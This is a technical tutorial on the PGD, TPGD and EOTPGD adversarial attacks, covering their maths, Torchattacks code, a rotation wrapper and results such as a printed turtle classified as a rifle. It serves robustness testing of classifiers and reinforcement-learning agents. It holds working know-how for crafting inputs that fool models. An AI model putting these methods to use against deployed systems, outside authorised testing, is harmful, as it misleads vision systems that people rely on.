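# TPGD and EOTPGD: two variants of projected gradient descent for testing robust models and agents

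## Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and what the two variants change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or worse output. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards how to act, have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered simulated cars' rewards by slightly changing the sensor readings that the cars' controllers acted on.

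Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of searching for such changes. It follows the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if each input value changed slightly. TPGD and EOTPGD are variants of PGD, and people mostly use all three to test models that are supposed to be robust. These attacks search directly for the worst case, whereas random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

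### What the attacker may do

A test result means little until the tester has specified the threat model, which consists of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

The main limit on the attacker's capability is the perturbation budget, written ε. Most work on PGD measures the change by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, but all of them may change by that much at once. The allowed inputs therefore form a box around the original, 2ε wide along each dimension. A common choice for colour images is 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

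This limit is a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats badly. They defend it by arguing that a model which fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. The limit also has to be sensible, because with more than 0.5 per pixel an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could then do better than guess.

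A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either query the model or build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. White-box access can make an attack much stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a hardened network that correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Seven steps of white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same seven steps computed on an independently trained copy of the network reduced it only to 64.2%, and steps computed on a copy without the hardening barely lowered it, to 86.0%.

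Evaluations of defences therefore normally assume white-box access. When a defence is randomised, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker knows the distribution from which the model draws its random numbers, but not the numbers it will draw.

### One PGD step, worked by hand

The attack tries to increase a loss, which for a classifier is usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3. The attack succeeds once another label becomes more probable than the correct one, but the loss can rise a good deal before that happens. For example, a fall in the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 multiplies the loss by almost five without changing the predicted label.

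PGD raises the loss by repeating one update:

x' ← Π(x' + α·sign(∇L))

Here x' is the current altered input, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The gradient has one entry per input value, positive where a small increase in that value would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1 (or 0, where the gradient is exactly zero), and the step size α sets how far each value then moves. This step suits an L∞ limit, which restricts only the largest change to any value, so changing every pixel is allowed whenever changing one by the same amount is. For a small step, no other change of the same maximum size raises the loss faster. The projection Π moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The method is called "descent" by convention, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

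Before the first step, PGD usually adds a random offset, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each input value. The attacker then repeats the update for a chosen number of steps and may run the whole search again from other random starts.

This example uses an input of three numbers, with ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 and an invented gradient. The steps below follow the order in the code of Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for the PyTorch framework (Kim, 2020).

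| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input x | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.990 |
| After the random start | 0.520 | 0.195 | 0.995 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.8 | −0.003 | 2.1 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After a step of 0.02 | 0.540 | 0.175 | 1.015 |
| After clipping to x ± 0.03 | 0.530 | 0.175 | 1.015 |
| After clipping to the range 0 to 1 | 0.530 | 0.175 | 1.000 |

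The second value has a gradient hundreds of times smaller than the others but still moves a full step. The first value exceeds the budget, so the first clip moves it back to the edge. The third stays within the budget but exceeds the maximum pixel value, so the second clip lowers it to that maximum. If the signs stay the same, one more step takes the input to (0.530, 0.170, 1.000), a corner of the allowed region, where it stays until a sign flips.

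The settings matter because the search can run out of steps. Torchattacks defaults to ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps. The box is then 16/255 wide, so a value that starts at the wrong edge needs eight of the ten steps to cross it. Kim also requires images scaled to between 0 and 1, with any further normalisation done by a layer inside the model. If someone normalises the images beforehand, they are testing a different ε from the one they intended.

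Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work has improved on PGD's results somewhat, but its update is still used. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on video frames, uses the same sign step and projection in one of its baseline attacks, but starts from zero perturbation instead of a random one.

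### Defences, and why a failed attack proves little

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it to give the right answers on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem in two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss on input x with correct label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the altered inputs the attack finds. They trained their hardened CIFAR-10 network this way, with seven-step PGD as the inner attack.

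Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. For an agent, the equivalent measure is average reward under attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. With its weights unchanged, that same network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, a single step of size ε, then 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

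Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack checks only some of the points within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define robust error as the probability that some point within the budget gets the wrong label. Finding one such point proves that the model is not robust on that input. If the attack finds none, one may still exist, so the inputs counted as robust can include some on which the attack missed. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no point within the budget gets the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the particular inputs checked, and that current methods often work only on networks designed for them.

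The overestimate of robustness may be only slight when a reasonably tuned attack is used on an ordinary adversarially trained network. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compares step sizes on published models, using 100 steps and five restarts throughout. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 61.87% with a step size of 2ε and 60.72% with ε/4. An attack that adjusts its own step size lowered this to 59.86%.

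Gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attack and a weak model looks robust, can make the error far larger. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for another attack library, gives the example of a network layer that sets all but its k largest values to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby, though all the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven appeared robust because of effects of this kind. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

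Randomised defences are one common source of the problem. They make the model's output vary between runs on the same input, for instance by resizing the image at random or redrawing the network's weights each time. A gradient from one run describes only that run, and the next may point in a different direction. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that defences which inject noise into a network often owe most of their measured robustness to this effect on the gradients. When such a model scores well against plain PGD, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model is strong or the attack unsuitable. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an attack that averaged over the defence's randomness and took gradients through all the defence's parts left most detection scores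 5 to 10 points lower than 20-step PGD did, but it was slightly weaker than PGD on one of the three datasets.

### What TPGD and EOTPGD change, and what their names mean

TPGD replaces the cross-entropy loss against the correct label with the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's outputs on the clean and altered inputs, and tries to increase it. EOTPGD keeps the cross-entropy loss, but each step follows the average of several gradients taken from separate runs of a randomised model. In the Torchattacks code, PGD, TPGD and EOTPGD use the same sign step and projection, and the same default budget, step size and number of steps. The only other difference in the update is that TPGD starts from much smaller random noise.

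The T in TPGD stands for TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' version of adversarial training (short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"). TRADES is a defence that trains a model on altered inputs, and TPGD is the routine that makes those inputs, used as an attack in its own right. Kim lists it as "PGD in TRADES". TPGD uses a single model and compares its output with that model's own earlier output. Although the T is easily misread as "transfer", TPGD is not designed as a transfer attack, which an attacker builds on one model to fool another.

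EOT stands for expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues used against defences that transform the input at random. The name fits EOTPGD a little loosely, because neither the original attack nor the Torchattacks version transforms the input. Zimmermann (2019) introduced the attack in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, where the target was a network with random weights. The Torchattacks version runs the model several times, so any randomness must come from the model.

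Both the names and the citations in the literature can mislead readers. Zimmermann called EOTPGD "averaged PGD", or A-PGD, and Kim shortens this to APGD. Elsewhere, including in the library's present documentation, APGD means the attack that adjusts its own step size. Duan and colleagues cite the TRADES paper for TPGD and the Adv-BNN paper for EOTPGD, so a reader who looks up either attack finds a paper proposing a defence. Zimmermann devised EOTPGD to test the Adv-BNN defence.

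## How TPGD works: attacking the model's own clean prediction

### From the TRADES objective to an attack

TPGD makes no use of the correct label, and the reason lies in how Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES. They split a model's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model labels wrongly without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but would label differently after some change within the budget.

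Reducing natural error takes correct labels, as in any ordinary training. For boundary error, Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound that does without them. They drop the condition that the model must be right on the clean input, which can only make the quantity larger. What remains is the probability that the model's own label changes somewhere within the budget, whatever the correct label may be. A label either changes or it doesn't, so this quantity has no useful gradient, and they replace it with a smooth loss L between the two outputs. The full training objective is:

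min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x' of L(f(x), f(x')) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model with weights θ gives for input x, y is the correct label, and x' ranges over the allowed inputs. A smaller λ puts more weight on stability but usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat. Whereas the inner maximum in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the output for x' with y, the one in TRADES compares it with f(x). Zhang and colleagues point out that developers could therefore also use unlabelled data in the second term.

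TPGD is a search for that inner maximum, run on a finished model. The factor 1/λ has no effect on the search, because multiplying a gradient by a positive constant leaves its signs alone. Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy between the two outputs as L in their multi-class experiments, whereas Kim describes the loss as KL divergence, but the attack is the same either way. If p stands for the clean probabilities and p' for the altered ones, the divergence is:

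KL(p ‖ p') = sum over classes k of p_k · log(p_k / p'_k)

The cross-entropy between the two outputs equals this sum plus the entropy of p. That entropy stays constant while the attack changes x', so the two losses have identical gradients.

Zhang and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of their finished networks with ordinary PGD and other existing attacks, not with this routine.

### The algorithm in code

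The Torchattacks version is short enough to describe in full:

1. Run the model on the clean images and store its logits, which are the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Detach them, so that no gradient flows through them later.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
3. Run the model on the altered images and compute KL(p ‖ p').
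4. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to the altered images, and apply PGD's sign step.
5. Clip the result as in PGD, and repeat from step 3 until the steps run out.

The order of the KL arguments is easy to misread because the formula puts the clean output first, while the code puts the altered output first. The code follows PyTorch's KL function, which takes the log-probabilities first and the reference distribution second.

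TPGD has the same defaults as PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. These are close to the settings Zhang and colleagues used for training on CIFAR-10 (0.031, 0.007 and 10). Because the search starts almost at the centre of the box, a pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge in about four steps. Kim's own usage example sets 7 steps, so "TPGD with standard settings" is ambiguous, and a paper should state the number of steps.

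The function accepts labels so that users can call it like any other attack in the library, but it ignores them, so passing the wrong labels causes no error and doesn't change the result. TPGD also has no targeted mode. Its loss measures only how far the output has moved from the clean output, so an evaluator who needs a targeted attack has to use a different one.

The function runs the attack once and returns the final images, whether or not the predicted label has changed. Users who want restarts have to write the loop themselves and keep any successful result for each image. If the model is randomised, the stored clean output comes from a single forward pass, so part of the measured divergence is random variation between passes.

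### Why the attack needs a noisy start

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They are equal at the clean input, so the loss is at its minimum there and its gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so if the attack started at the clean input, none of its ten steps would change the image. Zhang and colleagues add the noise for this reason.

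Cross-entropy PGD doesn't have this problem, because its gradient at the clean input normally vanishes only if the model already gives the correct label a probability of 1. A random start is therefore optional in PGD, but TPGD doesn't work without one. If a TPGD implementation gives a robust accuracy exactly equal to the clean accuracy, a missing random start is the first thing to check for.

What the noise does becomes clear from an approximation that holds close to the clean input. For a small change δ:

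KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = sum over k of p_k · g_k g_kᵀ

Here g_k is the gradient of the log-probability of class k with respect to the input. There is no term linear in δ because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. F is the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians usually compute with respect to a model's parameters but which is computed here with respect to its input. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the clean input.

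The gradient of ½ δᵀFδ is Fδ. If the starting noise is n, the first step is then roughly:

α · sign(Fn), where Fn = sum over k of p_k · (g_k · n) · g_k

The product g_k · n is the amount by which the noise shifts the log-probability of class k. These random shifts determine which class gradients the first step follows, and in which direction. The size of the noise hardly matters, because the sign function discards it. Noise of about a quarter of one brightness level (on the scale from 0 to 255) leads to a full step of two levels.

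Random noise alone would be a very poor attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, cite a bound by which the chance that a random vector lines up with any fixed direction falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also note that the rank of F is at most the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the dataset has ten classes, so multiplying the noise by F confines it to at most ten directions, all of which the output is sensitive to. They also observe that F is small where the model is confident. The sign function restores the step length there, unless the gradient is so small that rounding errors determine its signs.

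If the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the worst direction is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. Zhao and colleagues find this eigenvector by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a random vector by F and rescaling the result. The first step of TPGD is one such multiplication followed by the sign function, and the next few steps roughly repeat it while the approximation holds.

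The changes δ and −δ give the same value of ½ δᵀFδ, even though one may push the model towards an error while the other makes it surer of its original answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore check the loss on the correct label and reverse the change if that loss has not risen, but TPGD has no such check.

Suppose a two-class model gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8. If the starting noise lowers this to 0.799, TPGD keeps lowering it, and the label may eventually change. If the noise raises it to 0.801, TPGD keeps raising it. For a linear two-class model the direction never reverses, so about half of all runs fail, however weak the model is. With more classes and a curved loss surface, later steps can reverse direction, but a single run can still miss a weakness that another run with different noise would find.

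### How the gradient differs from that of cross-entropy

The approximation no longer holds further from the clean input, where it is easier to use the exact gradient with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy against the correct label, this gradient is p' − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for KL divergence as p' − p. TPGD is therefore PGD with the label y replaced by the model's clean probabilities p. The same substitution appears in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022), which writes the ordinary adversarial training loss as KL(y ‖ p') and the stability term in TRADES as KL(p ‖ p').

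Suppose a model's clean output over three classes is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the correct class first, and its output after one or two attack steps is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| | Correct class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean output p | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Altered output p' | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy gradient, p' − y | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| KL gradient, p' − p | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

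Following the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the other two. Following the KL gradient continues the existing shift from the first class to the second and does not change the third logit, because that class's probability has not moved. At the clean input, the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the KL gradient is zero.

The KL gradient is smaller, but the sign function removes that difference. The proportions between the entries still matter, because the gradient for each pixel is a weighted sum of them. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the first logit by 1 and the second by 1.2, and lowers the third by 1, per unit of change. Its cross-entropy gradient is −0.4 + 0.36 − 0.1 = −0.14, so PGD darkens it. Its KL gradient is −0.1 + 0.12 = 0.02, so TPGD brightens it by the same amount.

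TPGD and PGD differ less when the clean prediction is more confident and correct. With a clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), p is nearly equal to y, and corresponding entries of the two gradients differ by at most 0.02. On inputs like this, TPGD behaves much like PGD once it has left its starting point, so the two attacks differ mainly on inputs where the clean prediction is unsure or wrong.

Cui and colleagues prove that the KL loss has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a weighted squared error between differences of logits, which acts only on the clean output. The other is a cross-entropy with soft labels (probabilities in place of a single correct class), which acts only on the altered output. In TRADES, each update of the weights changes both outputs, so both parts contribute. TPGD stores and detaches the clean output, which leaves only the cross-entropy part.

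Cui and colleagues make this argument about knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy a fixed "teacher", but the algebra is the same when a stored clean output replaces the teacher's. They treat the inactive squared-error part as a defect and let it act on both outputs. In their tests, this raised a distilled student's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, from 71.03% to 71.60%, but it raised robust accuracy after adversarial training on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) only from 30.20% to 30.42%. These gains are in training, so they give no strong reason to expect a better attack. A TPGD built on the modified loss would still need its noise, because a squared difference also has zero gradient where the two outputs agree.

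Some papers write the divergence in reverse, as KL(p' ‖ p), and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The order barely matters close to the clean input. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that both orders have the same local Fisher geometry, and in the example above they give 0.027 and 0.029. The two values differ more for larger shifts. If a two-class output moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the order used in TPGD gives 0.37 and the reverse order gives 0.51.

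### What a TPGD result measures

A high KL divergence means that the output has moved a long way, which is not the same as a wrong answer. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) draws this line when it describes TRADES as finding the input with the greatest difference in predicted distribution, instead of the most adversarial one. The two can come apart even in a three-class example. Suppose that, from a clean output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the budget allows either of these outcomes:

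| Altered output | KL divergence | Cross-entropy loss | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) | 0.186 | 0.357 | Unchanged |
| (0.45, 0.46, 0.09) | 0.153 | 0.799 | Changed |

The first outcome has the higher divergence, although it only reshuffles the two incorrect classes and leaves the correct one unchanged. An attack that perfectly maximised KL divergence would therefore produce this outcome and record no error, even though one that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would find an error.

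Wei and colleagues use the term "pseudo-attack" for a change that raises the loss without altering the top class, and they present it instead as a weakness of attacks that maximise cross-entropy alone. They propose maximising the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence. The second outcome in the table maximises that sum, but it also maximises cross-entropy alone, so adding KL does not solve the problem in general.

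Their evidence comes from training. Networks trained on examples from the combined loss kept 70.15% accuracy under AutoAttack (the ensemble of attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*), compared with 64.93% for KL alone and 62.37% for cross-entropy alone. These figures use a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so they are not comparable with L∞ results. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the attack's loss, because the KL figure is the paper's result for TRADES as a whole, and TRADES changes both the attack and the loss used to train the weights.

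Other training comparisons have had mixed results. *LTD* (2021) reports that earlier work got better robust accuracy by using cross-entropy examples in TRADES, while *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found KL examples better when extra training data was available. None of these comparisons shows which loss finds more errors in a finished model, which is what a tester needs to know.

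Inputs that the model already gets wrong need separate treatment, because TPGD doesn't use the correct label and can move the prediction towards it. If the second class in the example had been the correct one, this would have happened when TPGD shifted the prediction from the first class to the second. Ordinary PGD rarely does this because it pushes away from the correct label.

Suppose a model labels 850 of 1,000 clean images correctly. TPGD changes the predicted label on 300 of those and happens to correct 40 of the 150 that the model got wrong. Accuracy on the altered images is 59%, but robust accuracy is 55%, because the model labels only 550 images correctly both before and after the attack. The clean input is itself within the budget, so an image that the model gets wrong without any attack cannot count as robust. Wei and colleagues calculate robust accuracy this way. They also report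 an attack success rate, which divides the successes by the number of inputs that were correct to begin with, here 300 out of 850, or 35%.

### When to choose it

TPGD is the natural choice for testing the stability of a model's predictions. Stability matters when a later stage of a system uses the probabilities themselves, because a large shift then does damage even if the top class stays the same. It matters similarly for a reinforcement-learning policy, which often outputs a distribution over actions and may have no correct action to compare it with.

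An evaluator without labels doesn't have to use TPGD. They can run ordinary PGD against the model's own predicted class, which provides a usable gradient from the first step and aims directly at changing the prediction. TPGD is still worth running as well, because it follows different gradients wherever the model is unsure.

When labels are available, there is a stronger case for measuring a classifier's robust accuracy with cross-entropy or margin losses than with TPGD's loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) defines the margin loss as the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so raising it above zero always produces an error. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −1 for the correct class, +1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the rest. In the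 three-class example, it would lead to the same step as TPGD, but only because the third probability happened not to change.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared cross-entropy with two margin-type losses. The margin loss was the most reliable on average, but it did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between losses within a run always produced a stronger attack than using the corresponding single loss. The study did not test KL divergence, so it doesn't rank TPGD, but it suggests that any single-loss result is incomplete.

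TPGD is least informative about a model trained with TRADES, because TRADES uses this same attack during training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that the training sometimes produces gradient masking, which makes robust accuracy appear far too high even when it is measured with ten-step PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Yu and colleagues released with their TRADES code, 1,000 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 56.43%, while an attack that targets each wrong class in turn reduced it to 53.07%.

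## How EOTPGD works: averaging gradients over randomness

EOTPGD averages gradients at each step. This changes the result only if the gradients differ, so a tester has to know where the randomness comes from. In the original form of the technique, the attacker supplied the randomness.

### Expectation over transformation

Ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A notebook for ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an attack library from IBM) uses targeted PGD to make a classifier confidently label a photograph of a tractor as guacamole. When the notebook rotates the altered picture by 22.5 degrees, the classifier confidently labels it a tractor again. The perturbation is still there, but the attack optimised it only for the upright picture.

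Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by moving the transformations into the search. Expectation over transformation (EOT) starts from a distribution T of random transformations t, such as rotations, and looks for one altered input x' that works well on average over all of them:

max over x' of the average over t from T of [ log P(target label | t(x')) ]

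Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic distribution, so the attack estimates it. At each step it draws new transformations, computes the gradient with respect to x' through each one, and updates x' using the average of these gradients. Instead of fixing a budget ε, Athalye and colleagues subtracted a penalty for visible differences, which they measured in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with results for an L∞ budget.

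They chose the target labels at random and tested each finished example on views that they had not used to make it:

| Test | Views per example | Given the target label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle (target: rifle) | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
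| Printed baseball (target: espresso) | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The flat images came from ImageNet. The transformations rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaled them by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifted them, changed their brightness and added noise. For the 3D objects, the attack changed the surface texture and treated the whole rendering process as the transformation. Each step averaged over 40 poses, but new poses took a lot of computation, so up to 80% of them came from the step before. The results behind the 83.4% figure varied widely, because the attack worked poorly on a minority of the objects. For the printed objects, the distribution also included camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printer's colours.

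An example needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues found that surviving rotation alone takes less change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling. At the extreme, no example can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The method also provides no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution.

The reason for this cost is that gradients from different draws partly cancel. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, a paper on a defence that adds noise to its input, compare two quantities. If g is the gradient for one random draw, the most that a single shared change can raise the average loss is approximately

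ε · ‖average of g‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An attacker who could make a different change for each draw would gain ε · (average of ‖g‖₁), which is never smaller. Suppose two equally likely draws have the gradients (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Separate changes would each raise the loss by 1.5ε. The average gradient is (0, 0.5), so a shared change gains only 0.5ε, and the attacker needs three times the budget for the same effect.

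### Zimmermann's averaged PGD

A defence can also supply the randomness itself. Adv-BNN, the defence that Zimmermann examined, is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a Gaussian distribution for its weights and draws new weights for every forward pass. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues, who designed it, had attacked it with one draw r per step. Zimmermann called this "naive PGD" and replaced its gradient with an average over draws:

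naive PGD: x' ← Π(x' + η·∇L(x', r))

averaged PGD: x' ← Π(x' + η · average over r of ∇L(x', r))

Here η is the step size. In Zimmermann's tests, the averaged attack found many errors that the naive attack had missed.

These formulas add the gradient itself, whereas Kim's update averages the gradients and then uses the sign of the average for the PGD step. The order matters when the noise is skewed. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +0.1 in nine draws out of ten and −2 in the tenth. Its mean is −0.11, so darkening the pixel raises the average loss. An attack that takes the sign of one draw at a time brightens the pixel nine times out of ten, and taking more steps doesn't correct this. The sign of an average over 20 draws is correct about 88% of the time.

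EOTPGD raises the average of the losses, not the loss of the averaged prediction. The difference matters for a model like Adv-BNN, whose final prediction averages many passes (Zimmermann used 40). If p is the probability of the correct label, the gradient of −log p is −∇p/p. For the same change in probability, a draw with p = 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one with p = 0.9, so much of the averaged gradient comes from draws on which the model is already failing. To attack the averaged prediction directly, a tester can wrap the model so that it returns the logarithm of the mean probabilities over several passes, then run ordinary PGD on the wrapped model.

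### The algorithm in code

The Torchattacks version goes through these steps:

1. Start from a random point, as in PGD.
2. Set a running total of gradients to zero.
3. Run the model on the current images, compute the cross-entropy loss and add its gradient to the total. Do this `eot_iter` times.
4. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of the total's sign.
5. Clip the result as in PGD, and repeat from step 2 until the steps run out.

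The code doesn't divide the total by the number of gradients, because the update uses only the signs of the total. It computes the gradients one after another, so EOTPGD needs about as much memory as PGD but takes roughly `eot_iter` times as long.

By default `eot_iter` is 2, so ten steps take 20 forward and backward passes. The documentation describes the setting as the number of "models" the attack averages over, which fits a Bayesian network, where each draw of weights is in effect a different model. In the 2020 report, Kim called the same setting `sampling` and set it to 10 in the usage example, with only two steps. A paper that gives only "standard settings" for EOTPGD therefore leaves out the most important number, the value of `eot_iter`.

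Unlike TPGD, EOTPGD has a targeted mode. The Torchattacks documentation also lists `eot_iter` as an option for APGD (which adjusts its own step size), APGDT (the targeted version of APGD) and UPGD (which offers a choice of losses, including a margin loss). It defaults to 1 in all three, which means no averaging, so a tester has to raise it for a randomised model.

Averaging can also be combined with TPGD's loss, although Torchattacks has no built-in attack that does this. Ye and colleagues train their defence against ten-step PGD on the KL divergence, averaging four draws at each step. They also average four noisy outputs on the clean image to get the reference distribution, which makes it steadier than the single pass plain TPGD uses.

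### On a deterministic model, EOTPGD is PGD

The Torchattacks code doesn't sample transformations itself, so averaging has no effect unless the model is random. If the model is deterministic, every pass gives the same gradient g, and the total is `eot_iter` · g, which has the same sign as g. EOTPGD then takes the same steps as PGD from the same starting point, but computes `eot_iter` times as many gradients.

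If a paper reports different scores for the two attacks on a deterministic model, with the same budget, step size and number of steps, the gap probably comes from different random starting points. It can't come from averaging. Rounding on the graphics processor can add a little to the gap; Kim warns in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch* that some operations give slightly different results from run to run. To confirm that the attacks match, a tester should fix the random seed before each one and set `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True`.

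A model can also be random in use but deterministic under attack. Dropout, which switches off random units in a network, is normally active only during training, but some defences keep it on at test time. Torchattacks has a setting that controls whether dropout stays active during an attack, and the sample call in Kim's README turns it off. If a defence depends on dropout, turning it off leaves EOTPGD with no randomness to average over, and the attack targets a different model from the one in use. A tester can check for this by running the model twice on the same image, in the mode the attack uses, and seeing whether the outputs differ.

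### Adding transformations in code

People use the name EOT both for averaging over the model's own randomness, as Torchattacks does, and for averaging over transformations that the attacker adds. An attacker might add transformations to a deterministic model so that the example survives being photographed, or in the hope that it will also fool other models. With Torchattacks, this takes a small wrapper that transforms the images before the model receives them:

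```python
import torch.nn as nn
import torchattacks
from torchvision import transforms as T

class RandomlyRotated(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model):
        super().__init__()
        self.model = model
        self.rotate = T.RandomRotation(
            22.5, interpolation=T.InterpolationMode.BILINEAR)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.model(self.rotate(x))

attack = torchattacks.EOTPGD(
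    RandomlyRotated(model), eps=8/255, alpha=2/255,
    steps=30, eot_iter=10)
adv_images = attack(images, labels)
```

Each forward pass now rotates the whole batch by a new random angle, so each step averages over ten angles. The rotation must be differentiable because the gradient passes through it to reach the pixels. EOTPGD still applies the budget to the unrotated images, because the rotation happens inside the wrapped model. If the original model is also randomised, the same loop averages over both kinds of randomness.

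The ART notebook gets the same effect with ordinary PGD. A preprocessing step in front of the classifier makes ten randomly rotated copies of the image for each gradient, so the attack needs no averaging loop of its own. After 30 steps with ε = 8/255, the classifier still labeled the altered tractor image as guacamole at all five angles tested, from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees. These tests used the original classifier, without the random rotations. Testing on the wrapped model would rotate each image a second time, so users of the wrapper should also test on the original model and apply their own rotations.

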